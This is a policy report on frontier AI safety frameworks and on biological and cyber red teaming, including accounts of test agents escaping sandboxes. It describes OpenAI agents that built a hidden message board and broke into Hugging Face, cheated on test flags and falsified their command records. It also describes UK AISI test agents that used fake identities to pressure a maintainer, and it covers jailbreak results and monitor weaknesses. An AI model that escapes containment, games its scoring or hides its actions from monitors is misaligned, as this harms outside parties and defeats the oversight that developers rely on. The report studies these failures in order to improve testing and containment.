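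When the study ranked Anthropic first, the company's policy still included its own promise to pause. OpenAI's proposed vetoes would address one of the study's main criticisms if they become part of a framework that outsiders can hold the company to. California's SB 53 may discourage precise commitments, because vague ones are harder to violate and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework.

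### Flexibility and competition

The companies defend their flexibility partly on the technical grounds that they do not yet know which tests will reveal a dangerous ability or which safeguards will work. A rule written too early could force them to run useless tests. This is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a weaker reason not to specify who decides or what happens if the safeguards fail.

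Their other defence concerns competition, and Anthropic has made it most fully. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A promise to pause unilaterally could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but says it wants to prepare for it.

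The case for relaxing safeguards because a competitor lacks them is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already offers an unguarded model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, criminals can use that model, so a second company prevents relatively little by withholding an equally capable one. But one laboratory's runaway agent does not make another's any safer, and two could do more damage than one. If a framework has an exception for competitors at all, it should probably be limited to misuse.

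Companies could all keep promises that depend on their rivals without any of them holding back a model. If each of three companies will hold back a model only when it is confident that the other two will, all three might do so, or none might. Companies will also struggle to gain that confidence while their competitors' frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could lower their standards together over time.

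Some evidence from OpenAI supports critics who expect voluntary promises to give way under commercial pressure. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned senior executives that security was inadequate months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

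The pauses later in 2026 count in the companies' favour. OpenAI stopped its largest planned run in August and training of its newest models in September, and Anthropic stopped general releases in November. These pauses had a commercial cost, and no government ordered them. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company, and warnings from its own staff had not been enough to make it stop. A company that pauses voluntarily also chooses when the pause ends, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

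Anthropic and OpenAI now say that voluntary measures are not enough. Anthropic's policy states that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in September that the company wants mandatory national requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the laboratories to act jointly and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives.

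At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass. Anthropic plans to publish its own framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the two companies choose different measures of progress, each will find it hard to tell whether the other has slowed down.

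## Red teaming for biological risk

Developers define their biological thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, is met if a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon. The only conclusive test would be to let someone try, so evaluators use substitutes: written questions, expert probing, planning exercises, and laboratory work with harmless materials. So far, models have appeared to give less help in tests that more closely resemble real laboratory work.

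### Question sets and expert probing

A question set is the quickest of these tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model of 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists on it, even within their own specialities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports a score of 0.56 on the same test, against an expert average of 0.22. UK AISI has its own set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher.

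Question sets work best for ruling danger out, since a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide anyone through it. High scores are harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Once models score more than twice as well as experts, evaluators can learn little about added danger from a further rise.

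In expert probing, specialists work with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and rate how much it adds to what they could do alone. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its own panel and one from the consultancy Deloitte. The reviewers said the model helped experts work faster and cover more ground, and two biologists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. They also found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones more likely to work, invented some citations and data, and offered optimistic plans that it retracted when questioned. A multiple-choice test would have missed most of these faults. But the reviewers could spot the errors because they were experts, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a novice would get from the model.

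### Planning with and without a model

To measure uplift, evaluators need to compare people who have the model with a control group that doesn't. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

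The uplift ratio was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections. Two trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, had found no significant uplift. Models had probably improved since then, but in groups of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can change the average substantially.

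Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long task each under one of the two conditions. Participants with model access could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

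Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

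UK AISI found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for work with viruses. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with the internet group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the model would be about 54%, which is less than three times as high. The institute tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check its grading.

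The size of the uplift also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in a small planning trial. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the aim was to estimate the marginal risk of release, meaning how much Beam would add to what people could already get. The difference was not statistically significant, which in such a small trial is weak evidence either way. Using an existing model as the baseline makes sense for a release decision, but like the reference models in the EU's Code of Practice, it can hide a gradual build-up of risk.

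### The Active Site trial

Unlike these planning trials, a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, required participants to do the laboratory work themselves. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 and describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 people also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

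The five tasks represented the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models produced no detectable benefit on this measure.

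Other measures were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with models than without. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

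The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

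Participants' views help explain the result. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells properly teaches a beginner more than reading a description of it.

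Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast is a considered guess, but it suggests why people are more reassured by a null result in the laboratory than alarmed by a high test score.

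### Whether newer models change the picture

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the final weeks. By December 2026, all of these models were more than a year old, and much of the evidence on their successors comes from the developers.

In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plants or plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that such work would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Anthropic called the result its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise.

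The exercise alone is limited evidence. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure what people could have done without it. If the six teams had been ranked at random, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. In a separate exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to construct catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

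Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also believes that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So the newer models can give trained people more help, though how much more is uncertain.

It is still unclear whether models help novices in a laboratory. UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they could check. UK AISI's summary gives no figures for a comparison group, so it doesn't overturn the Active Site result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

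### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

If a model may be able to help with a weapon, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and evaluators have to attack those safeguards instead. The best-documented example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. A language model uses these rules to generate thousands of example requests and answers, which are used to train smaller models to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. These classifiers then monitor conversations with the main model and can stop an answer partway through.

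*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that, for the first public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six answered.

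That prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In automated tests, the new version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The practical version did not go through the harder 3,000-hour test, which was done on the prototype.

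Testers later found universal jailbreaks against classifiers of this generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors. The main change was to judge each answer together with the request that prompted it. The final version also adds a first check that uses very little compute. It reads signals inside the main model and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute.

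| System | Attack attempts | High-risk weaknesses found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Requests and answers judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A "high-risk weakness" here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one such weakness, which took 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

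The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Refusals are also low, at one query in 2,000, and some of those were presumably justified, so the rate of false refusals is even lower. The gain in robustness is less certain. Assuming attempts are independent, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one weakness about 48% of the time if the final version were as weak as the two-stage one, and about 12% of the time if it were as weak as the previous generation.

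The choice of attackers matters as much as their number. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and a state laboratory might try harder.

These refusal rates understate how cautious Anthropic was with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a weaker model. These blocks were separate from the cyber classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5's return. An August update reduced the biology diversions by about 85%, mostly helping people with questions about health or education. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular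 design still goes to the weaker model.

Broad blocking protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but much of the burden falls on biologists who want to develop drugs. To reduce that burden, Anthropic verifies legitimate researchers and gives them wider access. That makes identity checks part of the safeguard, so red teams should attack those too.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI measures safeguards mainly by the effort needed to defeat them. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step method in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies its conclusion. A later paper, which the institute introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example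 safety case that connects such test results to decisions about a model.

The order of the steps is useful because it makes a developer define success before seeing the results. A safeguard that stops curious amateurs may be adequate for one model but not for another. If the developer hasn't specified beforehand which attackers matter, the same red-team result could support either conclusion.

The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. Testing can also run in rounds. OpenAI says that between May and August 2025 the institute attacked prototypes of the company's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again.

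By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the time required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, experts needed 10 minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Developers have concentrated their defences on biology, so models can be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies puts the time at about five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours in 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. That year it also announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

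Seven hours is a long time for someone acting on impulse but a small part of any serious weapons project. That figure also covers only the first discovery, and a second person who learns the method may need a few minutes. A novice would probably take far longer than the institute's experts, though, and a developer that monitors its service might ban the account first. UK AISI adds that a model's compliance doesn't prove that its answer is correct or that a novice could use it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on harmless science questions, one cut Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49% and the other cut it to 32%.

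In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so strong safeguards on one model fully protect the public only while rival models are either well guarded or less capable.

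### What 300 failures prove

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.00994, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives approximately the same bound.

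If a product has enough users to generate 100,000 attempts, a 1% upper bound on the success rate still allows for about 1,000 successes. The actual number could be much lower. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 100,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, and there would be a 97% chance of all 300 test attempts failing. To lower the upper bound to one expected success in 100,000 attempts, the team would need about 300,000 independent attempts, all of them failures.

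The harder problem is that a red team's attempts may not be independent. A team may try 30 small variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Attackers outside the laboratory aren't independent either, because they read the same forums, build on one another's partial successes and copy whatever works. If the 1,000th attempt succeeds and the attacker publishes the method, most of the next 99,000 could succeed too. The number of successes then depends less on the original success rate than on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness. This is a reason to test the speed of repair as well as the safeguard, as the fourth of UK AISI's steps implies.

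The same caution applies to Anthropic's 198,000 attempts. Most were probably not independent, because people searched for a jailbreak by adjusting one message after another. The upper bound of about one universal jailbreak in 66,000 attempts, which assumes independence, is therefore probably unreliable. Hours of effort are a more sensible unit. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one every 580 hours, or three weeks' work for a team of five. Even this estimate assumes that every hour is equally productive, although attackers learn as they go.

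### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Red teaming may overstate biological risk because a model's help with written tasks may not carry over to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, finds mixed evidence of uplift and suggests that it may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The Active Site trial also left out several obstacles, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real novice would face all of these obstacles, usually with the model's safeguards switched on.

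Others think the tests understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were new to both biology and using models, and 40% of those with model access never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. The trial lasted eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker may have years to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat the novices using them, which also suggests that people will get more from the same models with practice.

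Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In Anthropic's chemical tests, users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. Experts can catch the mistakes that would defeat a beginner, so a model might increase the danger from a small trained group more than the danger from a large number of amateurs. There are far fewer such groups, but each is closer to succeeding.

The model's own behaviour could also lead to underestimates. Anthropic noticed that a version trained not to refuse, which it used for some tests, still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but it judged that this didn't affect its conclusions. A model that recognises a test might also hold back without saying so.

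Both sides have good arguments, but mostly about different tests. Written tests probably overstate what a novice could do at a laboratory bench, while the one large laboratory trial probably understates how much current models can help, especially people with training. A release decision depends on which kind of attacker the developer's safeguards are meant to stop, so averaging the two results would not give a meaningful estimate.

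Better trials would narrow the disagreement, but they are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. One of the people who worked on it wrote for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A standing trial could help. It would repeat the same harmless tasks for each generation of models, with more participants to allow for low success rates. The results would usually come too late for a decision on a particular release, but they would show whether the gap between performance on written tests and in laboratory work was closing. In the meantime, developers can do what Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and apply the safeguards for a threshold when they cannot rule out that a model has reached it.

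## Red teaming for cyber risk and the Hugging Face breach

Cyber evaluators can let a model carry out a whole attack on a network they own, whereas biological evaluators have to work with harmless substitutes. This makes the results easier to interpret than a score on a virology test, but the tests are more dangerous to run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face, and agents that UK AISI was testing targeted real people.

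### From puzzles to real software

In the simplest kind of cyber test, the evaluator hides a piece of data, called a flag, behind a weakness in a program, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. These isolated puzzles measure single skills, such as turning a known weakness into a working attack. They are easy to run and score, and evaluators can grade their difficulty by how long a human expert would need to solve them. But the model starts out knowing what to attack and that a weakness probably exists. Against a defended company, it would have to find its own way in, get past several layers of security and avoid setting off alarms.

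ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using in July 2026, is a difficult set of 898 such puzzles. In each, the model has to exploit a specified software weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the breach. At least one model had therefore solved each of the other 700, or 78%. That figure pools every attempt by every OpenAI model, so a single model might score much lower. Some of the 198 turned out to have no solution, so even a perfect model could not score 100%.

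A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which an agent attacks a simulated company or industrial plant network over many steps without human help. Ranges measure whether a model can combine separate skills into one long attack and recover when a step fails. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's ranges, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

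Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that the model could finish a long attack, but not how reliably. The seven failures would also matter more on a defended network. An evaluator can reset a range and let the model try again, but a failed attempt on a real company may alert its staff, who can close the route and watch for the next attempt. These scores predate Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so they probably understate what Anthropic's current models can do.

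In the most realistic kind of test, evaluators give the model real software and ask it to find flaws that nobody knows about. They count the flaws that experts confirm, judge how serious each one is, and check whether the model can write a working attack. This test comes closest to measuring the ability described in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which its model Astra reached in September. Scoring takes skilled people because there is no list of correct answers to check against. If the model finds a flaw, the evaluator has to report it to the software's maker before somebody else uses it. A flaw found in a laboratory may also not be enough to break into a real target, which may run a different version of the software or have other defenses.

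Even the most realistic of these tests does not include a working organisation defending itself. The Hugging Face breach provided some evidence about that situation, although nobody planned it as a test.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability. A legal duty to test models before public release would not have covered the research model.

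Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many had no internet access, but they could use a shared internal service to install software packages. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in that service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed signs of both at about that time. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the rest of the sequence:

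- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocked the service offline. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it, took it down and revoked their credentials.
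- **7 July:** Cyber evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led the company to start stopping ExploitGym runs.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

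Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated others, sending them hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

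The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and Hugging Face's systems, and used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed limited internal data. No puzzle or range score from before July could have established that agents could do this to a real company with real defences. But hundreds of agents worked together in the breach, whereas most cyber tests measure one agent at a time.

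### A faulty test and a real attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, because they were stuck on a test. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

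OpenAI's scorer did not in fact make that check. It would have accepted the flags the agents already had, so the intrusion could not have improved their results. If nobody had noticed the cheating, OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody could solve. The benchmark could have overstated the models' skill at the intended tasks and failed to measure the much more worrying skills they were using instead.

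Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. Others left the message board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Participation was common but not universal, even among copies of the same model. This variation offers developers little reassurance, because 700 agents were more than enough to carry out the attack.

### Who stopped it, and how long it took

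Perez stresses that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The company's staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But the company's defences may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and the attack was already winding down after that.

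OpenAI traced the main intrusion to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found one of OpenAI's internal addresses. Neither company could easily have confirmed the source without the other's records. If the victim had kept poorer logs or said nothing, the source might have remained unknown for much longer.

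The more serious delay came before the breach. Responders knew on 27 June that agents under test were communicating and moving through the network, two weeks before agents in later runs reached Hugging Face. They could have stopped the evaluation but decided not to. The staff who led the response on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board, although other employees had seen signs of it in May. A better shutdown mechanism would not have helped with either failure.

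The shutdown also took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version that had seen little use. This delay is one reason to practise a shutdown before an emergency.

### What OpenAI changed

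OpenAI has since built stronger sandboxes and added network barriers, so that breaking one of them should not be enough to reach the internet. It continually uses its own models to attack these barriers. It also expanded its training for situations like the one in July, rewarding models that stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

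The largest change is that OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, during all training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After an alert of the highest severity, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI wants shutdown in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic.

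The 30-minute rule fairly directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff let a run continue even though the alert was genuine. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how the system grades them. Half an hour seems short enough for the pace of events in July, when the message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents and 1,000 messages. It might be too long for a faster group of agents, or one that already had the access it needed.

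OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which did not run on the evaluations in question, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is encouraging but probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, and a later incident may involve different behaviour.

There are also reasons not to depend on written reasoning alone. In July, agents worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. Network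 monitoring that runs on machines the agents can't reach is a useful second check. The alerts in June and July came from a general security tool of this sort, not from a review of the agents' reasoning.

### The UK AISI incident

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI discovered that agents in its own cyber tests had gone beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. The tests compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 such actions across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, or 3%.

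In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. But UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have reliably prevented harm.

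| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Restricted, but agents got round the controls | Allowed deliberately |
| Cyber safeguards | Reduced | Switched off |
| Extent | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | 10 of 122 runs |
| First security alert | 27 June; evaluation continued | 28 July |
| Time from that alert to ending the tests | About three weeks, with a short interruption | Within an hour |
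| Who stopped the harmful activity | Hugging Face, possibly helped by runs ending | A project maintainer, then the institute's staff |
| Known harm | Compromised servers, copied code and data | None found |

UK AISI responded much faster than OpenAI and ended all the runs without first having to establish exactly what had happened. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and gone unnoticed for three days. The institute had no dedicated live monitor for the evaluation, and it caught the agent only because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

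The two incidents have similar causes. In some of UK AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. On another occasion, UK AISI had accidentally made a cyber test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. Still, checking that a task has a solution is one of the easiest precautions.

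Other testers have also given models internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the partner had accidentally left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August, in transcripts the search had missed. OpenAI reports that a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests its models, gave agents access to the public internet.

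### Testing as a hazardous activity

The EU's Code of Practice calls for measures such as extra tools, more computing time and a model that doesn't refuse to make capability tests informative, but these also make the tests dangerous. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is good for customers, but a developer that tested only the guarded version would not learn what someone who stole the model or used a jailbreak could do.

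The usual answer is to run the unguarded model in a sealed environment. However, a model that can't download tools may do worse than a real attacker would, and the developer may then underestimate the risk. UK AISI is trying to limit this problem with detailed network controls that allow only what a test needs. It will also require justification for internet access, monitor evaluations live and check that tasks are solvable. Its principle is that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

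OpenAI's experience shows how hard that principle is to follow. The company had set up its internal package service partly so that agents would not need to contact public websites, but the agents used the service to get out. Any system that several agents share is part of the boundary, whatever its purpose. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

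Mandatory red teaming would increase the number of organisations that run powerful models without safeguards, by adding California's proposed independent assessors and the EU's external evaluators. Some of them will have smaller security teams than OpenAI or the British government, and a mistake at any one could affect people uninvolved in the test. A law that requires dangerous-capability testing should therefore require the tester to contain the model, monitor it throughout, and be able to end the test at once. Officials could make these conditions part of an assessor's certification. The law should also make clear who has the authority to stop a test, since the staff on call on 27 June had grounds to do so and let the run continue. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, exempts some testing altogether.

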